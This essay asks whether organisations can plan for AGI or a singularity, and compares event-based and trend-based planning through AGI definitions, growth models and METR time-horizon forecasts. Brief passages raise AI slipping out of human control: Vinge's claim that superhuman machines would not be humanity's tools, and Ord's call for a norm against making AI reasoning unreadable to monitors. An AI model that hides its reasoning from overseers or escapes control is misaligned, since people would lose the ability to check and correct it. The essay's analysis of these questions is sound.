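# Can the singularity be planned for? Forecasting AGI versus preparing for gradually more autonomous AI tools

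## The singularity, AGI and more autonomous tools: what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it. Some people expect its arrival to bring on a "singularity", a supposed period when AI drives change so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. This prospect is difficult for any organisation that plans a decade ahead. Some people who run AI companies or advise on AI think AGI is too vague or uncertain to plan around, and would rather prepare for tools that do a little more on their own each year. Others answer that plans should include the largest changes because those need the longest preparation.

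Part of the disagreement comes from the vocabulary, which is in poor shape on both sides.

### AGI, superintelligence, agents and tools

AGI has no agreed test. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. The journalist George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

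Much of the confusion comes from conflating how many kinds of work a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, and learn a good deal about the world in the process) wrote clumsily but could attempt almost any task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that this breadth was already AGI. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do, and from less reading.

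Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that it would be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. This mix-up is a serious problem for planners, because preparing for software that works like a competent colleague has very little in common with preparing for superintelligence.

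The terms for AI tools are also unclear. Tool-like AI does bounded tasks at a person's request and leaves goals and final decisions to people. In one usage, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition and noted that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over how it completes them. The paper also cites research in which some users hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go.

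Autonomy is how much of a task an AI system does without a person steering or checking it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. AI tools for writing software cover most of this range.

- At the low end, a programmer types and the AI suggests the rest of the line. The programmer takes the suggestion or ignores it, and does all the planning.
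- Further up, the programmer describes a small program in a few sentences. The AI writes the whole thing, and the programmer reads it, tries it and asks for changes.
- At the high end, the AI runs a project overnight. The developer Dan Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that starts a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, five times a day with nobody at the keyboard. The agents sort through reported problems, repair failed automatic checks and build features that Holloran requested the night before. Then they submit the changes, and Holloran reviews and accepts them.

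Holloran's agents work for long stretches unwatched, but the arrangement remains fairly tool-like because Holloran still requests the features and decides which changes to accept. If Holloran let the agents accept their own changes, Holloran would move from approver towards observer, even with the same model. Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy and can choose it separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, while a simple one that does sums in the background all day has a lot. So a hospital or a school system has some say in how much it lets next year's models do unsupervised, even though it has no say in how capable they will be.

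In late 2026, the strongest AI models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the length of tasks models can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

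### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his colleague. In a passage that does not mention thinking machines, he recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them.

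The statistician I. J. Good described the idea behind the singularity without using the word. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought that human survival depended on building it early.

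Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded" and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the intelligence had to be superhuman, because otherwise technology would only produce riches that nobody properly absorbed. He also argued that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

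The inventor Ray Kurzweil then made the word popular with the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* summarises his forecast, which extrapolated from the long record of steady doublings in computing performance. He predicted that machines would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human one) by 2029, and that the singularity would follow by 2045. In a 2024 interview on the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil kept to both dates but said machines would probably pass the Turing test sooner. His idea of the singularity had shifted slightly by then, and his 2024 book presents it as a merger of people with machines.

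### Three claims under one word

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on advanced AI, distinguished three claims that people were making under the name "singularity". Each claim has a modest version and a strong one.

Kurzweil claims that technological change accelerates because each advance helps produce further advances. On this view, anyone who expects the next thirty years to bring only as much change as the last thirty will expect too little. The strong version of the claim adds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, which a forecaster can use to predict when AI will cross some threshold.

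Vinge claims that prediction has a limit, because minds smarter than ours would produce a future different in kind from anything before. On the strong version of this claim, that future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played chess as well as it does.

Good's claim is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, so improvements multiply as in a nuclear chain reaction.

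The modest versions support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend today's curve for computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong limit on prediction, because the forecaster is claiming to foresee what superhuman minds will produce. It also contradicts the strong version of recursion, because minds running at the speed of electronics should make progress faster than the old curve predicts.

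Chalmers passes on some arithmetic, originally Yudkowsky's, that shows why recursion tempts people to use the mathematical word. Let computing speed double with every two years of design work, and let the designers be AI programs that run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three:

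2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In Chalmers's argument, computing speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. Chalmers acknowledges that this is physically impossible but still thinks the argument gives some reason to expect speed and intelligence to go far past the human level in a fairly short time. The calculation covers only speed, and extending the argument to intelligence requires assuming that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which Chalmers grants a critic might deny.

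These differences affect planning. Someone who trusts the smooth curves has a date to work with. Someone who accepts Vinge's strong claim may have a date but nothing to put in the plan for the years after it. Whether that rules out planning is a separate question. Anyone who expects fast recursion has to plan for a short warning time, the interval between when people see an event coming and when it happens.

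### Two ways to plan a hospital

Training a radiologist takes about a decade from the start of medical school, so a hospital deciding how many to train faces a lead time of about a decade. Lead time is the time between deciding on a preparation and having it work.

One planner names an event, estimates its date and works backwards. The planning target (the future state or event that a plan is built around) might be AI becoming able to do all the intellectual parts of a hospital doctor's job, with 2033 as the planner's best guess. On that forecast, a student who starts training now will finish some years too late to be much use reading scans, so the hospital should cut training places and spend the money on nurses and beds. It should also start talking to lawyers and regulators now about who is responsible for a diagnosis that no doctor made, because the law also changes slowly.

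The other planner extends present trends and prepares for the next step. Suppose the hospital's software marks suspicious scans for a doctor to read. Next it will probably draft the report for the doctor to sign, and after that it may order a follow-up scan and tell the doctor later. For each step, the planner wants a short contract, staff training in checking the output, and a rule about who is responsible for mistakes, but leaves training places as they are.

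The event planner and the trend planner would agree on most things. Both want staff who can check the software, and neither would sign a fifteen-year contract for it. Decisions the hospital can reverse within a year or two hardly depend on AGI. The planners disagree about commitments with long lead times, where each can fail badly. If AGI arrives in 2053, the event planner will have left the hospital short of radiologists for twenty years. If it arrives in 2033, the trend planner will have handled every annual upgrade sensibly but will still have a decade's worth of students training for work that software does.

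Preparing for gradually more autonomous tools also requires forecasting. METR expresses progress as a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In January 2026, Cotra tried to extend that trend by one year, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The best model then had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for a recent speed-up. By early March a new model had measured about 12 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, already thought the forecast much too conservative. The measurement was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues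 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. So a planner who prepares only for the next step still has to guess how big it will be, with increasingly limited measurements to go on.

Most businesses probably lean towards the trend planner anyway. The opinion piece in Communications of the ACM describes them as not much interested in singularities far in the future, and focused on agents that take over drudgery. (It does not find this reassuring. It calls the merger of people and machines unlikely, but regards a singularity by automation, with people subject to uncaring machines, as a disturbing threat that ordinary business practice is already helping along.)

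Many organisations have neither kind of plan. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in a 2024 essay that very few of them were seriously accounting for continued AI improvement, although their plans often stretched a decade or more. He wrote that between planning for nothing and planning for superintelligence, "nothing always wins". In his account, managers hear from believers about a superintelligence beyond human comprehension that will save or doom everyone, which they cannot do anything about, and from sceptics about marketing hype, which they need not prepare for.

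Mollick thinks doing nothing is a mistake even if the sceptics are right about the technology. Firms and institutions had barely begun to absorb the AI they already had, so its spread into everyday use would bring years of disruption even if the technology advanced no further. Mollick advises preparing for several possible futures at once, including AGI.

The dilemma depends on treating superintelligence as the far end of the choice. If the far end is instead AGI, in the sense of software that can do a radiologist's thinking, the hospital has plenty to do about training places, buildings and liability. The trend planner also avoids the dilemma, by choosing a target small enough to act on, but leaves the hospital with no response if the believers turn out to be right. Superintelligence is the hard case because the believers' own account of the event seems to leave a planner with nothing to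 prepare.

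## Whether an event beyond prediction can be planned for

A short argument seems to excuse planners from thinking about the singularity at all, however likely they believe it is.

1. Planning means comparing the outcomes of different actions and choosing among them.
2. After a singularity, nobody can predict outcomes.
3. So no plan can cover a singularity.

The claim that events after a singularity can't be predicted comes from Vinge, whose 1993 paper describes how science fiction writers came to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now placed it in the near future. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said that people can no more imagine events after a singularity than a flatworm can imagine opera, and that this makes long-term thinking impractical "almost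 by definition". He spent the rest of the talk on futures without a singularity, where planning might still be useful.

"Nobody can predict" could mean that nobody can foresee the details, which is true of most events people plan for. It rules out planning only if it means that nobody can say anything about the event, not even that one outcome is likelier than another. Several writers attacked this stronger claim in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of replies by Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom, David Brin and others. One contributor pointed out that predicting something only requires giving some futures a higher probability than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence strongly favored it. Hanson, an economist, disputed Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish. He argued that goldfish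 fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a fair amount about minds in general. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stop at a wall.

Some things would stay predictable because physics would still apply. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list limits that would apply to any machine. Signals cannot travel faster than light, computing uses energy, and an experiment on a living body takes as long as the body takes to respond, unless someone can simulate it accurately. But they concede that these limits cannot easily be used to tell whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, which hospitals would want to know. So Vinge's critics are right that some prediction is possible, but they have not shown that much of it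 would be useful.

Bostrom, a philosopher, pointed out that if the singularity were totally unpredictable, nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could tell whether a present action made the result better or worse. But Vinge wrote in his 1993 paper that "we are the initiators", free to set initial conditions that make things less hostile to people than they might have been. That advice makes sense only if some initial conditions predictably lead to better results than others, so Vinge cannot have meant that the singularity is totally unpredictable.

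People could still plan even if nothing could be known about life after a singularity. A planner would have no reason to expect one action to lead to a better outcome after the singularity than another, so they could choose between actions by their effects before it. A hospital, for example, would still need radiologists until the singularity, though knowing when it will happen would help the hospital plan.

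### Why the date is unstable

Suppose that a single number, I, measures the capability of AI (a large assumption in itself), and that it starts at 1. A common way to model AI that helps to improve AI is

dI/dt = k·I^(1+a)

Here k sets the pace at the start, and a sets how strongly extra capability speeds up further improvement. When a is zero, I grows by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. When a is above zero, the percentage itself rises as I rises. Solving the equation gives

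I(t) = (1 − a·k·t)^(−1/a)

The bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·k). At that moment I becomes infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. With k at 0.5 a year, the results are:

| a | Rise in the growth rate each time capability doubles | Capability after 2 years | Capability after 4 years | Becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 4.0 | infinite | 4 years |
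| 0.2 | 15% | 3.1 | 12.9 | 10 years |
| 0.1 | 7% | 2.9 | 9.3 | 20 years |
| 0 | none | 2.7 | 7.4 | never |

After two years, the curves for 0.2, 0.1 and zero are within about 12% of one another. Nobody can measure AI capability that finely. METR's confidence interval for a single model's time horizon, mentioned above, spanned more than a factor of ten. Yet the 0.2 curve becomes infinite eight years later, the 0.1 curve eighteen years later, and the zero curve never does. Small values of a are the hardest to plan for, because halving a from 0.1 to 0.05 adds another twenty years.

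Using published estimates does not help much. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same equation with a set to 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Capability then becomes infinite after 16.65 months if the 4.5 months describes the initial growth rate, or after 19 months if it is the actual length of the first doubling. They stress that these figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

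They also prove that if a planner cannot rule out values of a very close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even if the planner is sure that a is positive. For example, let k be 0.5 again, and let every value of a between 0 and 0.5 be equally likely. The median date is then eight years away, but there is a one in five chance that the wait is longer than twenty years and a one in ten chance that it is longer than forty. The chances of very long waits fall so slowly that the average is infinite. The eight-year median correctly summarizes this planner's beliefs, but it is a poor basis for planning a hospital. Genewein and colleagues likewise write that when growth is exponential or faster, margins of uncertainty widen so quickly that a mean or median forecast "may not be very informative for decision-making". They advise forecasters to use several models at once and revise them often.

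In 1960, as Li and colleagues recall, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors arrived at a date of this kind by fitting a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the world's population was still finite. Growth had slowed decades earlier, partly because parents have fewer children when the children are likely to survive and the parents can expect a pension.

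AI would run into limits too. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers usually think the equation might describe part of the growth and then fail, as an exponential equation does when a population fills its habitat and its growth curve flattens into an S. Genewein and colleagues expect the same flattening and say nobody knows where it would begin.

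Suppose each generation of AI needs at least three months to design and train the next. At most four generations then fit into a year, and if each improves on the last by a finite amount, capability never becomes infinite. Ord finds that a fixed delay of this sort removes the singularity from the model, as do Li and colleagues. Growth can still be fast, as in Ord's example of dI/dt = I·log(I), which outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. In that world, a planner waiting for the singularity would see enormous changes without the singularity ever happening.

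These limits do not make a singularity predictable. In slides for a 2005 talk, Vinge notes that a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". If AI levelled off at a million times its present capability, its growth curve would have no mathematical singularity, but people might still be unable to follow what was going on.

### What a plan needs from a forecast

A plan may need any of four things:

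- a date for the event
- a picture of what things will be like afterwards
- warning, meaning some sign that the event is close while there is still time to act
- influence beforehand, meaning something people can do in advance that changes the odds or limits the damage.

Hardly any plan needs a picture of the aftermath, a date, advance warning and influence over what happens all at once. The argument about prediction rules out most or all of the picture of the aftermath, and the growth models show that any estimated date will be unreliable. Neither rules out warning or influence, unless one assumes total unpredictability, a view Vinge himself did not hold to.

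People make plans with these gaps all the time. Someone who insures a house does not know whether or when it will burn. Someone who writes a will knows they will die but not when, and has only a vague idea of the world their heirs will live in. A health ministry preparing for a pandemic knows neither the year nor the virus. It pays laboratories to look out for unusual illnesses, which gives it warning, and it stocks masks and funds vaccine research, which gives it influence over the outcome. Mollick, in the newsletter One Useful Thing, observes that organisations already plan for recessions, election results and natural disasters, and asks why the future of AI should be different.

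One difference is that insurers have records of many thousands of past fires from which to price fire cover, and they know roughly how many sixty-year-olds will die next year. Pandemics are rarer, but there have been several in the past century or so. There has never been a singularity, and Genewein and colleagues point out that forecasters have no historical precedent to which they could fit a model of AI improving AI. Vinge made a similar complaint in 2007 about the largest dangers generally. A person choosing a diet can consult a study of thousands of other people, whereas humanity has "essentially one experiment to observe".

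Without a record of how often an event happens, nobody can calculate a fair insurance premium for it or show that a government is spending the right amount on preparation. But people have prepared for unprecedented events before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had no past nuclear exchanges from which to estimate a rate. They still set up a hotline and negotiated limits on their weapons, because they could see how a war might start and what might make it less likely.

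Insurance and wills also work only if there is still an insurer to pay and a court to enforce the will after the event. A singularity might leave neither, or might leave money worth very little. So a fund that pays compensation afterwards is a bad model. Pandemic preparedness is a better one, because most of the effort comes before the event or early in it. But health officials know from experience that vaccines work, and people planning for a singularity have no comparable experience. Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and admitted that "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is".

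The amount of warning would depend on the speed of the transition. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) distinguishes a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. Vinge called the hard version "quite possibly beyond any rational planning" but was fairly hopeful about the soft one. So his concern about planning was mostly with abruptness, and even a very strange event could happen gradually.

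The growth curve itself would give late warning. Li and colleagues work out how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. This observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows exactly what each hypothesis predicts. If each improvement raises capability by 10% and a is 0.39, their formula gives roughly 30 improvements before the observer can tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error. By then capability has risen about 17-fold, and on average two-thirds of the time to the singularity has passed. Real observers have only product releases and partial reports, and they don't know the parameters. The forecast's percentage error also doesn't shrink as the event approaches. In this model, an observer whose estimate of the remaining time might be wrong by half with ten months left can still be wrong by half with one month left. Useful warning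 would therefore have to come from something more specific than a general sense that progress is speeding up.

Vinge himself treated the singularity as more open to planning than the image of a wall suggests. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computing professionals to distrust trend extrapolations and any "single grand projection". He advised them to work out several credible scenarios, watch for the symptoms of each, and perhaps try to prevent the bad ones, though he admitted that the scenarios would not cover every surprise. To get a soft takeoff, he preferred to encourage technology that makes people themselves more intelligent, so that researchers might keep up as events sped up. His friend Mike Gannis replied that humans carry millions of years of violent evolutionary baggage and might be worse candidates for such power than a machine built from scratch.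 Vinge thought this a valid objection. Their disagreement about how to influence the transition would be pointless if nobody could foresee anything about its course.

### Accepting what nobody controls

The programmer David Heinemeier Hansson (2025), in *Singularity & Serenity*, would rather not plan for the singularity. Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails and co-owns the software company 37signals, writes that nobody knows what the world will look like in four years and that nobody is in charge. He sees "a million independent agents" following incentives too strong to resist, with no way to pause or get out. He sees little good in worrying about a future one doesn't control, and chooses to find it exhilarating. He draws on the Serenity Prayer, the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, the Buddha and the idea of amor fati, the love of one's fate. He also calls anyone who is convinced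 either way about a coming singularity a fool.

This is sensible for most individuals. A nurse or a shopkeeper has almost no effect on when superintelligence arrives, and worrying about it does not improve anyone's odds. Some outcomes also stay bad whatever anyone does, and a planner needs some way to live with that. Vinge agreed with much of Hansson's diagnosis. He wrote in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government feared the result, since a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first.

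But the prayer also asks for courage to change what can be changed, and Hansson concludes too quickly that because nobody controls AI, nobody influences it. Nobody controls the number of road deaths, yet speed limits reduce it. If a million agents are following incentives, changing those incentives will change what they do.

Investment is the plainest example of how people's decisions affect the pace of AI progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI has been growing about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of about 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for rising investment in hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. If investment stayed level, effective computing power would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead. Boards and investors decide how much to invest, and governments can influence that through taxes, permits and export rules. Genewein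 and colleagues also list a deliberate slowdown, perhaps after a bad accident or a public backlash, among the things that might hold AI back, but they warn that commercial pressure and rivalry between countries may prove stronger.

In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026), Ord argues that people who study AI underrate changes in moral norms. He says intellectuals a century ago generally assumed that people would redesign future generations as soon as they knew how. People now know how, but hardly anyone does it, because they came to think it was wrong. Ord would like a similar norm against research that makes an AI system's reasoning unreadable to the people monitoring it.

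Ord's example for treaties is the nuclear bomber. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their bomber fleets, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Ord says someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart, where the other side's spy planes could photograph them. He suggests that rival countries might destroy matching numbers of AI chips in the same way.

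Neither example transfers easily to AI. Human cloning offers nobody a military advantage or a trillion-dollar market. Chips are smaller than bombers and harder to count, and Ord acknowledges that nobody knows how many smugglers have already taken into China. He accepts that years of work on verification might fail, but he objects when people think about the problem for less than a day, decide that it is probably impossible, and conclude that everyone will die.

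## How AGI is defined and dated, and how the forecasts have done

Scoring a forecast of AGI by 2033 requires a way to tell whether AGI has arrived. Several people and organisations have proposed tests, but an AI system might pass one years before it passes another, so the choice of test can change a forecast as much as any evidence about AI.

### Four tests for AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition describes something an employer or a finance ministry would care about, but it is hard to apply. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that it leaves open which tasks count and how much "most" is. One could measure work by hours, wages or number of occupations, and much of it is physical,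 such as lifting, driving or cooking. Automation also changes which work is economically valuable. People once earned a living doing arithmetic by hand, and that work lost its value because machines took it over.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed grades of AGI instead of a single threshold. An "emerging" AGI does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, the next two grades begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the top grade is for a system that outperforms everyone. To earn a grade, a system has to perform at that level across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills, but the researchers did not settle which tasks to test. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT "emerging". On their scale some kind of AGI therefore already exists, and forecasters have to specify which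 grade they mean.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks in a 2025 paper. *A Definition of AGI* takes a well-educated adult as the standard and lists ten abilities drawn from cognitive psychology, including reasoning, memory and perception. Each ability is measured with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people, and counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe deficits in long-term memory. A single score is convenient but can mislead. A system with full marks for everything except storing new memories would score 90%, yet it would retain nothing from one day's work to the next.

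Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and receive scores for them, needed criteria that a referee could check. Its best-known AGI question asks for one system that can do four things:

- hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, if someone gives it a robot body
- average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
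- solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt.

A referee could check the items on this list, but together they are an odd test of general intelligence. An AI might pass all four parts and still be unable to do an office job for a month, or fail the model car task despite being able to run a law firm. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasting platforms generally set a lower bar than the common definitions do, because the platforms need criteria that can be checked.

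### What happened in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people could decide for themselves whether it qualified as AGI, then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (quoted in the blog post *Reaching AGI*, Reece (2026)).

Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation that puts an AI into unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In OpenAI's announcement, the foundation's Greg Kamradt calls Astra the best model it has tested and a step change in handling new environments. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with standard test software that treats every company's model alike, and got a nearly perfect score with a custom adapter.

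Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI long before companies took up the term, was not persuaded. He told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. This contradicts Brockman only if they mean the same thing by AGI. Under OpenAI's charter, which doesn't list a creative spark as a requirement, a system that does everything Goertzel does, but faster, would be a strong candidate.

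So the best-informed people in the field could look at the same product and disagree about whether AGI had arrived. A hospital that had resolved to stop training radiologists "when AGI arrives" would not have known in September 2026 whether to act. Companies have the same problem when they use the term in agreements, as Microsoft and OpenAI did.

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, who studies technology and society, suspects that AGI's vagueness helps the people selling it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that a vague promise about a distant future keeps attracting money because nobody can check it, whereas a narrowly defined product such as insulin has trouble recovering from failure. This is a fair criticism of AGI as a slogan, but not of forecasters who publish dates and numbers that others can check.

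### Demonstration, deployment and transformation

Even with an agreed test for AGI, a forecast could refer to any of three dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish them: when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workplaces use it; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

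The gaps between these dates can be long. American factories began adopting electric power two to four decades before manufacturing as a whole became more productive. But software spreads faster than wiring. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users two months after its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption, so planners should not count on a delay as long as electricity's.

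The date that matters depends on what is being planned. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous from the day it exists, even if only one company has it. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to train needs to know when AI will be deployed, which depends on regulators and insurers as well as on the software. An education ministry can watch the labour market and has more time to adjust. In RAND's 2024 exercises on AGI, policymakers' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

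### Asking people

The simplest way to get a date for AGI is to ask people who work on AI. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and asked others how likely it was to happen by particular years. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

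That year was 2047 for machines able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The second date should be no later than the first, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Grace and colleagues had told respondents in both cases to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption, although Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as including deployment. A more likely explanation for the gap is that few respondents had a settled date in mind, and that "every occupation" made them think of surgeons and plumbers while "every task" did not.

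Both dates had also moved a long way in a year. The 2022 survey, which came before ChatGPT, gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Surveying the same profession with the same method therefore produced dates more than a century apart, depending on the year and the wording. The direction of the change is more informative than any of the four dates.

A survey respondent loses nothing by answering carelessly. Forecasting platforms try to fix this with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. One simple rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the lowest penalty wins. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. By saying 70%, the forecaster can expect an average penalty of

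0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

By exaggerating to 90%, the forecaster can expect

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

so honesty pays. The platform then combines many people's forecasts, which cancels some of their individual errors. On short, well-specified questions this works well.

On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The scoring rule helps much less with such long-range forecasts, because it applies only when the question closes. Someone who forecast 2070 in 2020 still has no score six years later. On real-money markets, a bet on 2045 also ties up the stake for two decades. Skill on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones either. In one tournament on catastrophic risks, superforecasters (people with outstanding records on questions about the next year or so) and subject experts spent months exchanging arguments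 about AI and still disagreed substantially.

### Extending a trend

Another way to get a date is to assume that a steadily growing measure will keep growing. AI forecasters use METR's time horizon more than any other measure. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. On a chart of horizons against release dates, where each step upwards is a doubling, the models fall close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

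If H0 is the present horizon, H1 the horizon that the forecaster is waiting for, and d the doubling time in months, then

months needed = d × log₂(H1/H0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Going from 16-hour tasks (two working days) to 160-hour tasks (a working month) takes 3.3 doublings, and going from 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks (about a working year) takes seven. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, but recent estimates are closer to four.

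| Target, starting from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 160-hour tasks | 13 months | 23 months |
| 2,000-hour tasks | 28 months | 49 months |

The choice of target affects the forecast as much as the rate of progress does. If the doubling time is seven months instead of four, AI reaches month-long tasks ten months later. If the doubling time stays at four months but the target is year-long tasks, the forecast date moves back by nearly fifteen months.

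Faisal reported that METR's November measurement for Astra was tasks of a working week, which moves the starting point for projections to 40 hours. If task length doubles every 3.6 months from there, it would reach a month in about seven months and a year in about 20.

The 40-hour estimate is uncertain. In March, METR (2026) attributed much of the error in such estimates to its choice of tasks. It had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the resulting error was often a factor of two in either direction. With an error of that size, Astra's true horizon could be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours. That is one doubling either way, which moves the forecast by only 3.6 months.

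Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people affects the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

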